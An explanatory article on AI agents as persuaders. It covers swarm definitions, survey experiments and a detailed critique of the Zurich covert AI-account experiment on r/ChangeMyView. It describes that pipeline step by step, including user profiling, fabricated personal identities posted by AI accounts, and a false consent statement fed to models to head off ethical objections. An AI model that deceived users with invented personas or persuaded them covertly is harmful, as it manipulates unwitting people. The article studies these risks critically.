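# AI agents as persuaders on live platforms and in simulated social networks

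## What agentic persuasion is and what one conversation can show

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. The AI is nearly always a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text that writes by predicting what comes next. Most research on AI persuasion uses single-conversation studies, in which a person reads one message from a model, or chats with it for a few minutes, and rates an opinion before and after.

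Agentic persuasion is persuasion by an AI system that acts over several steps (choosing targets, posting, remembering, adapting) rather than only answering one prompt. In newer experiments, researchers have placed AI accounts among forum users who did not know about them, had an AI keep in contact with the same person for weeks, surrounded one person with a group of AI agents, and built social networks whose members are all language models.

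### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot and an agent can run on the same model but differ in the program around it. A chatbot's program waits for a message, passes it to the model with the conversation so far, and shows the reply. The program does nothing after the user leaves.

An agent's program gives a language model standing instructions (a goal, perhaps a made-up biography), a memory that lasts across conversations, and a set of actions that the model can trigger by writing a command. The program then runs the model in a loop. In a very modest case of agentic persuasion, somebody who wants support for a new bus lane might give an agent an account on a neighbourhood forum. At each step, the program sends the model its instructions, some notes from memory and any new forum posts. The model writes out an action, such as a search for threads about parking, and the program carries it out and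 includes the results in the next step. A few steps later, the agent replies to a shopkeeper who worries about deliveries and saves her worry as a note. Two days after that, it posts a second reply tailored to her, without anyone asking it to.

At the ambitious end stands the AI swarm. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in the journal *Science* with 22 authors, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. Each comes in degrees:

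- Lasting identity and memory. A chatbot in a survey keeps track of perhaps ten turns. An account that has been on a forum for a year, and has notes on who argued what, keeps far more.
- Coordination toward shared objectives, with varied tone and content. A lone agent has none. Fifty accounts that post the same sentence have the coordination without the variety.
- Adaptation in real time to engagement, platform cues and human responses. Any chatbot adapts to the last thing its user typed; a stronger version would drop an argument everywhere because it fell flat in a hundred threads.
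- Little human oversight. A person might approve every post, or might set a goal and walk away.
- Reach across platforms, from one website to many.

Under Schroeder and colleagues' definition, a system either is a swarm or isn't. Treating the defining properties as matters of degree is more useful for comparing experiments, because an experiment can have plenty of one property and none of another. The definition also separates swarms from older botnets, which amplified a message through repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst liken a swarm to a social organism rather than a megaphone.

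None of the five properties concerns whether the messages are true or whether they work. Much of what Schroeder and colleagues write about swarms is also conditional. They say one adversary *could* operate thousands of personas, and the agents *may* run millions of small tests on their audience. The definition is a good description of what to look for, but it isn't evidence that anybody has built a system with all five properties, let alone that it would change many minds. The best measurements of changed minds come from single conversations, so that is the place to start.

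### How researchers measure a changed mind

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. The procedure was typical: participants read a consent form which mentioned that they might talk with an AI, and each was randomly assigned an issue. They answered three questions rating their agreement with a position on that issue from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. They were then randomly assigned either to talk with a model instructed to argue for that position or to join a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The chats could run from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, all participants answered the same three questions again and were debriefed.

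The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinion at the end, in percentage points. In an invented example, a thousand people chat with a model that argues for lowering the voting age to 16, and another thousand do not. Both groups start at an average of 40. At the end, the chat group averages 52 and the control group 43, so the effect is 52 − 43 = 9 points. The chat group's own rise of 12 points overstates the effect, because the control group rose by 3 without hearing any argument, perhaps from thinking about the question twice. The subtraction works because people are assigned to the groups at random, so apart from luck, the groups differ only in whether they had the conversation.

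Luck does leave small differences at the start, so in practice researchers fit an equation such as

after = a + b × before + e × treated

where "treated" is 1 for people who had the conversation and 0 for the control group. The fitted value of e is the effect, adjusted for where people began.

An effect of 9 points is an average. It could mean that everybody moved by 9, or that one person in ten moved by 90 and the rest stayed put. It is also a different thing from the share of people who changed sides, although papers report both in percentage points. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, counted the share of Americans who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Conversations with four AI models raised that share by 20.3 points, against 13.5 for a campaign-style video. Those numbers look huge next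 to a 9, but the measure is different. Somebody who goes from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" counts in full, and somebody who goes from strong to mild disagreement counts for nothing. (The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, whereas the typical chat ran to seven turns and about 600 words from the model. The comparison is between two things a campaign might buy, with no attempt to equalize the dose.)

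### What a conversation achieves on the spot

In the 2025 experiments, talking with a model moved opinion about one and a half times as much as reading a message it wrote. A 200-word message by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.94 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues put the gain at 41%, though 2.94 is 48% of the 6.1 they print beside it. For the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.60 points more.

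The same experiments tested what makes a model more persuasive. Personalizing messages to attributes of the reader added only 0.43 points on average, even though some versions gave the model a person's age, party, ideology and written reasons. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points over just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the effect reached 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, but 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The advantage of the fact-heavy instruction may not extend to other models. Chen and colleagues reused it word for word on newer models and found no overall gain in persuasion, and a clear loss with GPT-4.1.

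A comparison with human persuaders helps put these numbers in context. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired participants live with either a person or a recent AI model, and compared both groups with a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary crowd workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The top persuaders among the selected groups could win up to £1,000.

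| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The paper also reports averages of 12.9 points for AI and 7.3 for humans. These cover only the conversations whose participants answered a follow-up survey months later, and the human average combines crowd workers with debaters, so the two figures don't measure AI against experts. The table is a better guide to that comparison.

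The AI's advantage seems to come from writing longer replies faster. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly human length and speed, the models' lead over debaters who had trained against the AI fell from 4.1 points to zero. The constraint changed length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more. But the number of factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12, and that number correlated closely with persuasion for both humans and models.

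An agent posing as a person in a group chat cannot answer every message within a second with 300 words of statistics. It would be working under something close to the constrained condition, where the model was about as persuasive as a well-coached debater. Any advantage over human persuaders would then have to come from the number of agents, their persistence or their choice of targets, rather than from the quality of each conversation.

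### What one conversation leaves out

Everyone in these studies had agreed to take part. In the 2026 experiments, participants were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI, but they knew they were in a study, were paid about £12 an hour, and had little to do except read the messages, whereas real audiences scroll past. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would keep up demanding political conversations with an AI outside a survey, which suggests that the effects measured in the lab are larger than those in ordinary life. However, people who do not know they are the target of persuasion have less reason to be on guard, which could make persuasion more effective outside the lab.

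In a single-conversation study, the participant also hears only one side and gives their opinion on the issue immediately afterward. In an election campaign, a rival message may arrive the same afternoon, perhaps from an equally capable model.

Much of the effect of a single conversation fades over the following months, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future work whether further conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. They also point out that digital content varies far more in exposure than in persuasiveness per exposure, so for mass persuasion the number of people reached can matter more than how persuasive each message is. An agent that picks its own targets and returns to them changes exposure, which a single-conversation study holds fixed.

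A survey participant also hears from only one chatbot, so the experiments above provide no evidence about how several coordinated accounts would affect people. Such accounts can produce synthetic consensus, the false impression that many independent people agree. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. If they are right, ten accounts repeating the same mediocre argument might be more persuasive than one account making ten good arguments.

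The last omission is the spread of persuasion from person to person, which can also distort the measured effect. Subtracting the control group's average assumes that one participant's conversation doesn't influence another's answer. In the voting-age example, if the thousand people who chatted with the model persuaded some friends in the control group, that group's average might end at 46 instead of 43. The computed effect would then drop from 9 points to 6, although the model's total influence had grown. This problem is small in online surveys, where participants are strangers who rarely meet, but it could be serious on a social network, where people pass arguments on all day.

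These gaps bias the result in different directions, so the effect measured in a single conversation could be larger or smaller than what an agent could achieve among real people. Other designs fill some of the gaps but usually give up something else. One such design is the field experiment, which assigns treatments at random in a real setting. The best-known example in this area is the University of Zurich's experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The forum is a live platform, meaning a social site or messaging service whose users did not come there to take part in research. The grid sorts the main designs by who the persuadee is (the person or agent whose view the researchers measure), where the persuasion happens, how long it lasts, and how much the system decides for itself.

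| Type of experiment | Who is persuaded | Where | For how long | What the system typically decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-conversation study | People who consented | Survey website | Minutes | Wording only |
| Field experiment with AI accounts | People who may not know of it | Live platform | One thread, or as long as the accounts stay | Wording, and sometimes how to fit it to the reader |
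| Repeated contact | People | Survey site or messaging service | Days to weeks | Wording, and what to take up from earlier contacts |
| Several agents around one person | People | Group chat or mock social feed | Usually one sitting | Wording, and how the agents respond to one another |
| Simulated network | Language-model agents | Artificial social network | As many rounds as the researchers run | What to post, whom to answer, sometimes whom to follow |

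In the lower rows of the grid the system makes more of the decisions, and the last row has no human participants. Testing a swarm with all five properties would require the most demanding condition in every column: real people, live platforms, months of contact, and agents that choose their own targets. Such an experiment would be very difficult to justify. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that for those who have to defend against swarms, simulation "may be the only reliable window into how these systems behave". How much simulation can show depends on whether simulated users respond as people would.

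## The University of Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts argue with users of r/ChangeMyView. They did not tell the users or the forum's volunteer moderators. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, recalled on the podcast Community Signal that he found the researchers' message in the moderators' mail on 17 March 2025. The moderators told the forum in late April, in the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025). The researchers decided not to publish after the outcry over consent and invented identities.

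The results appear only in an unsigned extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which was never published in a journal. The researchers wrote it while the experiment was still running, so its numbers are interim. The original link stopped working within days. Retraction Watch downloaded the surviving copy and linked to it from *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

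### How a comment earns a delta

A thread on r/ChangeMyView starts when somebody posts a view that they accept may be flawed. A direct reply to that post, which the researchers call a root-level comment, must challenge or question at least one part of the view. Replies further down may agree with the poster or argue with other commenters. If a comment at any depth leads the original poster to reconsider or modify the view, the poster replies with "!delta" to credit the commenter.

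The researchers illustrate this with a thread about teachers' pay. The poster wanted schools to pay teachers more in subjects where hiring is difficult. One commenter objected that an English teacher would resent a physics teacher who earned more for similar work, and the poster gave a delta for raising factors the poster had ignored. Another commenter called the idea free-market thinking that doesn't suit a public good. The poster countered by pointing to extra pay for certain skills in the military. The commenter then earned a delta by replying that all teachers do basically the same job and asking why not raise pay for everyone.

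The poster did not clearly give up the original view in either case. A delta shows that a view shifted, but not by how much. On the 0 to 100 scale used in the survey experiments, a move from 40 to 41 and a move from 40 to 90 could each earn a single delta. The researchers' main measure, the persuasive rate, is the share of comments that received a delta.

### From a new post to an AI comment

The researchers compared three ways of producing a comment. In the Generic condition, the models received only the post's title and text. In the Personalization condition, they also received five attributes of the poster: gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the Community Aligned condition, the researchers used a model they had fine-tuned (trained further) on comments that had earned deltas before the experiment, so that it would learn the forum's style and unwritten norms.

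A new post went through these steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, judged whether pre-2024 knowledge was enough to answer the post. If not, the program skipped it. At least one of the models had training data that stopped in December 2023.
2. The program assigned the post at random to one of the three conditions, balancing the groups by topic and by how hard the post was to read.
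3. In the Personalization condition only, another language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the five attributes.
4. The models drafted 16 candidate replies. Generic and Personalization drafts came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Community Aligned drafts all came from the fine-tuned model, a version of GPT-4o.
5. A language model acted as judge in a knockout tournament that cut the 16 drafts to eight, then four, two and one.
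6. A researcher checked the winning draft for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted it after a random delay. The program drew the delay from a bell curve centred on 15 minutes, with a floor of 10 minutes and a ceiling of three hours.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released the three drafting models in 2024 and have since replaced them with much stronger ones, so the experiment is evidence about how persuasive AI models were in 2024. It is also evidence about the whole pipeline rather than a model's unselected output, because each posted comment was chosen as the best of 16 drafts, a step few human commenters take.

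The researchers also falsely told the models that users had given informed consent. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, continued "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". It was presumably meant to stop the models from refusing or watering down their replies.

The system chose the wording of each comment and, in one condition, tailored it to the reader. No step in the published pipeline has a model read the account's earlier posts or the poster's reply to its comment. This is a very limited form of agentic persuasion compared with the agent on the neighbourhood forum in the previous section.

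### What the researchers reported

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts that count toward the abstract's results. More than half of those posts were later deleted, so the researchers excluded them and analysed the remaining 478.

| Condition | Persuasive rate | 95% interval | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 0.180 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
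| Generic | 0.168 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community Aligned | 0.090 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 0.027 | 0.02 to 0.03 | – | – |

The human baseline includes only root-level comments. A comment counts as a success if a delta appears anywhere in the replies beneath it, which favors the human side. In the thread on teachers' pay, for example, the remark about free-market thinking would count even though the delta went to the follow-up.

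The researchers based the percentiles on all users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. They calculated the share of each user's comments that had earned deltas and ranked the AI's averages against these shares. Experts are users from that group who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. A persuasive rate of 0.090 was higher than the rates of nearly nine in ten users in the full group.

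The researchers describe the AI's rates as three to six times the human rate, though the top of that range is slightly low, since 0.180 divided by 0.027 is 6.7. They also report that the results hold across topics and readability levels, and when they control for how soon after the post a comment appeared. That control matters because the accounts replied quickly.

Personalization barely outperformed Generic. If the 478 posts were split about evenly, each condition had around 160, which works out to roughly 29 deltas for Personalization, 27 for Generic and 14 for Community Aligned. Building a profile from a user's last 100 posts and comments therefore added about two deltas, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Decoder reported the results under a heading about personalized AI showing the highest persuasive power, which is right about the order but misleading about the size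 of the gap. Personalization also added little in the survey experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

More surprisingly, the Community Aligned model, which the researchers trained on the forum's own winning comments, had about half the persuasive rate of models without that training. Perhaps the usual style of r/ChangeMyView is less persuasive than the models' default style. But the judge in the Community Aligned tournament also chose among 16 drafts from a single model, while in the other conditions it could choose drafts from three models. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and with so few deltas per condition, the true gap could be much smaller than it looks.

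The abstract's claim that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments also drew attention. Replies to the comments could show open accusations, but users may have had suspicions they didn't post. MacGregor, an ordinary user during the experiment, told Community Signal that he had picked out one of the accounts as a bot. He took it for a foreign government's misinformation campaign, was puzzled that its comments made no sense as one, and didn't report it. The forum's rules may have kept others quiet too. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to assure users that Rule 3 did not prevent them from discussing the fake AI accounts under that post, which suggests that users normally expect the rule to restrict such discussion.

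Reddit's own systems caught more of the accounts than its users did. In the Washington Post article *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, Ho (2025) relays the researchers' statement that they tried to launch 34 accounts and that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks. A shadow-banned account can still read the forum, but other users can't see its posts. Reddit may well have been reacting to how the accounts behaved rather than how their comments read, so these bans aren't evidence that it could recognize the text as AI-written.

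### What the accounts posted

Many of the comments were ordinary forum argument. One defended the seasoning of Costco's chicken, another explained why schools give detention, and another argued that the US is well suited to public transit. The comments that drew press coverage came from accounts that invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reprints a comment in which the account flippitjiBBer posed as a man who had been a victim of statutory rape at 15. The account genevievestrome posted "as a Black man" about bias and racism, and a third account claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder also describes an account that claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy, and others that posed as doctors, lawyers and veterans. Some accounts took extreme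 positions, such as jaKobbbest3, which argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

Striking examples can't show how common such comments were. After the disclosure, Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments in it. A typical comment was 226 words long. The study used a language model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, to read each comment separately and label the identities, sources of authority, and signs of agreement or disagreement in it.

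By this coding, 67.2% of the comments claimed or targeted some identity. First-person claims ("I work in tech") appeared in 42.9% of comments, and references to the other person's identity appeared in 46.1%. The 46.1% figure probably overstates how personal the comments were. Jaidka and Ahmed define targeting as a reference to characteristics of the person the comment addresses, but their own examples include groups that the thread was already about, such as "Teenagers" in a comment about teenagers and mental health diagnoses and "American tourists" in one about relations between the US and Europe. The 67.2% is better read as the share of comments in which identity came up at all.

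The comments often appealed to authority, with 74.8% citing outside sources such as laws or research, 64.7% citing personal experience, and 3.9% claiming formal credentials. A language model has no personal experience, so if the labels are right, nearly two-thirds of the comments relied at least partly on invented experience.

Disagreement appeared in 93.3% of comments and agreement in 72.6%, so at least 65.9% contained both. The typical comment conceded a point and then objected. But the forum requires direct replies to challenge the post, so almost any account that mostly wrote direct replies would score high on disagreement.

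Jaidka and Ahmed argue that the AI comments reversed the normal pattern on the forum. In earlier research on human counter-arguments, most comments made no appeal to authority, those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources, and agreement and disagreement were about equally common. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because the human figures come from other studies rather than from the same threads. They leave a comparison within threads to future work. The coding also records whether a tactic appears at least once, and a 226-word comment has more room for a concession, an objection, a citation and an anecdote than a two-line reply does.

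They also had the model look for eight kinds of mental shortcut, such as treating a vivid case as proof that something is common (43.8% of comments) or judging by resemblance to a stereotype (40.5%). Confirmation bias, the dismissal of contrary evidence, ranked fifth at 24.4%, although their summary lists it first among the especially prevalent shortcuts.

The authors checked the labels for these shortcuts most carefully. Two people reviewed 400 of the model's labels, and the authors rewrote the instructions to fix the errors. The revised labels matched the reviewers' judgments about 95% of the time, which the authors call an upper bound because they used the same 400 cases to find the errors and to test the fix. They did less to check the identity, authority and agreement labels, which produced the most quotable percentages in the analysis. For the identity labels, they reviewed 100 cases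 and found no systematic errors. For the authority and agreement labels, they relied on another study that had validated the same scheme in the same domain.

These findings cannot show which tactics changed minds. Jaidka and Ahmed studied the wording of the comments but not which ones won deltas. Even if they had matched comments to deltas, the tactics were not assigned at random, so a comment with an invented biography may have appeared in a thread where the poster was easier to persuade. Disagreement also appeared in 93.3% of comments, which leaves very few without it for comparison.

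The archive doesn't record which condition or model produced each comment, so the source of the false identities is unclear. The Decoder attributes them to the Personalization condition, but in that condition the pipeline gave the model a profile of the reader, not a character to play. The Community Aligned model seems at least as likely a source. It learned from human comments that would have included people's real experiences, and a model that imitates such comments will claim experiences it never had, such as working as a nurse.

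### How little back-and-forth there was

Different accounts of the experiment give different totals, mostly because they count different things.

| What | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts the researchers tried to launch | 34 | Ho |
| Accounts still active at the disclosure | 13 | CMV Mod Team |
| Accounts with comments in the archive | 33 | Jaidka and Ahmed |
| Comments in total | 1,783 | The Decoder |
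| Comments in the archive | 1,532 | Jaidka and Ahmed |
| Threads in the archive | 1,515 | Jaidka and Ahmed |
| Posts counted in the abstract | 1,061 | *Can AI Change Your View?* |
| Deltas in total | 137 | The Decoder |

The account numbers are consistent, since subtracting the 21 shadow-banned accounts from 34 leaves 13. MacGregor gave his figure of "31-ish" from memory, and Jaidka and Ahmed write 34 in their introduction but 33 in their description of the data. Since the archive covers 33 accounts, Reddit must have banned at least 20 of them, and some of the comments that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed may never have been visible to anyone on the forum.

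The moderators' figure of about 1,700 comments looks like a rounded version of 1,783. The researchers said that the 13 remaining accounts averaged 10 to 15 posts a day, which must be their combined total, because that rate gives 1,200 to 1,800 comments over four months. At 10 to 15 a day from each account, the total would have been well over 15,000.

The archive has about 450 more threads than the abstract has posts. Some of these may date from after the researchers wrote the abstract, and some lie outside r/ChangeMyView, since the archive spans five subreddits. The persuasive rates imply about 70 deltas on the 478 analysed posts, roughly half of the 137 in total. The rest presumably went to comments on posts that were later deleted, or to comments that the abstract doesn't cover.

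The archive contains 1,532 AI comments across 1,515 threads, so at most 17 threads, about 1%, contain more than one. Even those might be cases where two accounts happened to reply to the same post. In this archive, an account nearly always commented only once in a thread, whatever the poster wrote back, although Jaidka and Ahmed describe the accounts as "engaging users in live debate".

The archive has 251 fewer comments than the reported total of 1,783, and the missing ones could include follow-up replies. Even if all of them were follow-ups in the 1,515 archived threads, only 268 comments, or 15% of the total, would be second or later comments in a thread, and at least 82% of the threads would have a single AI comment. If some of the missing comments were in other threads, the share of follow-ups would be lower. This fits the published pipeline, which ends when the account posts.

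A poster who argued back, as in the thread on teachers' pay, would therefore usually have got no answer from the AI. The reported persuasive rates are more impressive in one respect, because human commenters had second and third chances to win a delta and the AI accounts mostly had only one. But the experiment involved very little of what distinguishes an agent from a message generator. Its closest laboratory counterpart is the single written message used in the survey experiments, rather than the conversation.

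## What an experiment on a live platform can measure

A result has ecological validity if it holds in the ordinary conditions researchers want to understand. The Zurich researchers based their case for a live experiment on this. In *Can AI Change Your View?*, they object that earlier persuasion studies took place in artificial settings, often with paid crowdworkers who knew they were being observed. People on r/ChangeMyView were posting for their own reasons.

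To show that a message changed anybody's mind, a realistic study also needs causal identification and an outcome measure that tracks what the researchers say they are studying. Causal identification means that the design can attribute a difference to the treatment, usually because the researchers assigned the treatment at random. Single-conversation studies do well on identification, reasonably well on measurement, and badly on ecological validity. The Zurich experiment has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

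Even the experiment's ecological validity is limited. r/ChangeMyView has almost 4 million users, but it is unusual because people go there to ask for arguments against their own views. In a message that the CMV Mod Team later published, the researchers called this an ethical scenario for testing persuasion. It is also an easy one, because the people posting have agreed to consider that they might be wrong. Applying the results to people who have not agreed to this, such as those arguing on a neighbourhood forum or voters in an election campaign, is extrapolation.

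### What random assignment can support

The Zurich program assigned each post at random to the Generic, Personalization or Community Aligned condition, so comparisons among these conditions can support causal claims. It had neither a human-comment condition nor a no-comment condition.

Take the gap between Personalization (0.180) and Generic (0.168), which is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. The researchers don't report how many posts each condition had. If the 478 analysed posts were split equally, each had about 159, and the standard error of the gap is

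√(0.180 × 0.820 / 159 + 0.168 × 0.832 / 159) ≈ 0.043

The 95% interval, the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about −7 to +10 points. The assumption that the groups were equal in size seems safe, because groups of 161, 161 and 156 posts with 29, 27 and 14 deltas would reproduce all the published rates.

The experiment did not show any benefit from personalization, but it didn't rule out a large one either, because the interval reaches +10. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.2 points, it would have needed around 16,000 posts per condition, about a hundred times as many as it had. The personalization also relied on guessed profiles that nobody could check against the real person, and wrong guesses would hide a benefit that accurate profiles might have.

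The same calculation gives a clearer result for the Community Aligned model, which trailed Generic by 7.8 points, with an interval from about 0.5 to 15. The experiment's best-supported causal finding is therefore that Community Aligned comments did worse than Generic ones.

The moderators objected that the researchers had used several models for different parts of the work, which could confound the results. This is somewhat of a problem for the Community Aligned comparison but little problem for comparing Personalization with Generic, because those two conditions used the same mix of models.

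### The comparison with human commenters

The claim that AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones rests on an observational comparison. The comments that the program placed could differ from those that people chose to write in many ways besides who wrote them.

The researchers addressed some of these differences by checking timing, topic and readability. They also tested whether the year of human comments used to calculate their percentiles was unusual, and found no significant difference between the human rate in that year and the rate during the experiment (p = 0.10). This result is reassuring, but a p-value of 0.10 is weak evidence that the two rates are the same.

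Adjustments like these correct only for differences that researchers measured. The program skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events, while human commenters could answer any post. If people are harder to persuade about recent events, this lowers the human rate, and controlling for broad topics would only partly correct for it. Many human comments are also quick remarks by people who aren't trying very hard. A fairer test would compare the AI comment with human comments of similar length, posted at a similar time under the same post.

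Another problem is that an AI account can win a delta without changing the view the poster ends up with. Suppose a poster opposes letting 16-year-olds vote and would be swayed by the point that many of them pay tax. An AI account makes the point after 15 minutes and gets the delta. A human who would have made it an hour later sees that it's already there and moves on. The AI is credited with a success, but the poster would have changed their mind anyway. Controlling for timing doesn't solve this problem. The researchers could have detected it by leaving some randomly chosen posts alone and comparing the total number of deltas that posters gave with and without an AI in the thread.

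Earlier successes may also have helped later ones, because the forum shows beside each user's name how many deltas they have earned. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, public reports put the AI accounts' totals at 6 to 12 deltas each, so by the end some of them would have looked like experienced debaters. For later comments, the experiment therefore measured the combined effect of the text and the account's reputation.

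The size of the advantage also depends heavily on the human baseline. The Zurich figure of 2.7% is close to the 2.3% in the hand-annotated sample of *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments on the forum. But *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) gives 10 to 15% as the typical share of counterarguments that earn a delta. Personalization's 18% would be 1.2 to 1.8 times that rate, and the Community Aligned model would be below it. I would not read the higher range as a correction, since the rate for selected counterarguments can differ from the rate for all direct replies without either being wrong.

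The researchers rely most heavily on this comparison for their most dramatic claim, that the AI's rank among expert users approaches thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI. That rank comes entirely from the part of the experiment without random assignment.

Some of the posters may have been bots. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) argues that, with so much AI-generated content on Reddit, the researchers may have been testing whether language models can persuade other language models. Nobody has published an estimate of how many posters were bots, so this is only a possibility. Bots would also have received human comments, so they could explain the AI's advantage only if they gave deltas more readily to AI-written text. Even if they didn't, their presence would weaken any claim about persuading humans.

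### The posts that disappeared

Alpert and Adams list deleted posts, which were 55% of the total, among the factors the study failed to control for. The researchers did exclude these posts, but doing so creates another problem because the posts were deleted after the AI had commented. The comment or the discussion it started could have influenced which posts survived.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Say AI comments earn deltas on 100 of 1,000 posts, a true rate of 10%. Suppose posters tend to leave up good discussions, so they delete 30% of the posts with a delta and 60% of the rest. That leaves 70 posts with a delta and 360 without, so the rate among surviving posts is 70 / 430, or 16%. The measured rate could also be too low, if people who lose an argument are embarrassed and delete the post.

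Deletion can even spoil the randomized comparisons if one condition led to more of it than another. The researchers don't report deletions by condition.

Putting the missing posts back gives a range of possible rates.

| Deltas | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 70, on surviving posts | 478 surviving posts | 14.6% |
| The same 70 | All 1,061 posts | 6.6% |
| All 137 | All 1,061 posts | 12.9% |
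| All 137 | All 1,783 comments | 7.7% |

The 6.6% figure holds if no deleted post ever earned a delta, and the 12.9% figure holds if every remaining delta belonged to a deleted post. The true figure for these 1,061 posts should lie between the two. The last row also includes comments on other forums and comments from shadow-banned accounts.

The 6.6% isn't directly comparable with the human 2.7% either, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that the AI was 2.4 times as persuasive. The 6.6% counts every deleted post as a failure, and the researchers don't report whether the human baseline includes comments on deleted posts. If it leaves them out, deletions lower only the AI's rate. The human baseline also credits a comment with deltas won by later replies beneath it, and it covers posts that the AI's filter would have skipped. The 6.6% is useful as a lower bound on the AI's own rate, and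 it shows how much the headline figure depends on how deleted posts are counted.

### What a delta records

A delta is one person's public acknowledgement that a comment changed their view. *Change My View?* (2026), which tries to forecast deltas from partial conversations, calls it an "idiosyncratic, binary signal" that almost certainly misses smaller shifts in belief. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) also warns that deltas may miss partial or unacknowledged changes. If so, the Zurich rates understate how often a comment had some effect.

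Deltas may also overstate persuasion, because they are partly a courtesy. Someone who has invited strangers to argue with them and received several thoughtful replies may feel stubborn if they award no deltas. A comment that opens with a concession, as many of the archived AI comments did, might earn more of these courtesy deltas without being more persuasive.

Deltas also cannot be negative. On a 0 to 100 scale, people who move away from the persuader's position lower the average, but on r/ChangeMyView, a comment that hardens the poster's view counts as zero, just like a comment the poster never read. If 18 posters in 100 gave a delta and 30 others became firmer in their original views, the persuasive rate would still be 0.18. A delta doesn't show whether the poster still agreed a week later, or how the comment affected the thread's silent readers, who probably outnumber the poster.

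The moderators pointed to OpenAI as an example of how to do this research ethically, since it had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. According to Alpert and Adams, OpenAI recruited testers to evaluate the arguments. This avoids experimenting on unwitting users, but it measures testers' opinions of the arguments rather than changes in posters' views. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, criticize OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on how persuasive raters thought a message was, because earlier research has rarely found a correlation between perceived and actual persuasiveness. A delta, despite its faults, is at least awarded by the person the argument was meant to persuade. A private survey of posters before and after the discussion would be better than either measure,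 although asking people to take it would tell them that they were in a study.

### Bots on Twitter and awards on Reddit

Other field experiments have had proper control groups. The price was usually a simpler treatment.

Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment in *Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models* on Twitter in January and February 2023. They wanted people who tweeted about sports, entertainment or lifestyle to engage more with news. They selected 28,457 US users, screening out accounts that a detection tool rated as likely bots, and randomly assigned them to replies from bots presented as women, replies from bots presented as men, or no replies. For two weeks, 28 bot accounts answered matching tweets up to once a day. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote a line about the tweet, such as praise for a baseball pitcher. The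 program then added a link to a news site and a suggestion to follow its account.

The treated users followed more news accounts than the control group. Those who got replies from "female" bots also liked more news posts, but only if they had already been tweeting about politics. The bots had no effect on how much people shared news, or on how much they tweeted about or liked political content. Most of the observed effects were small.

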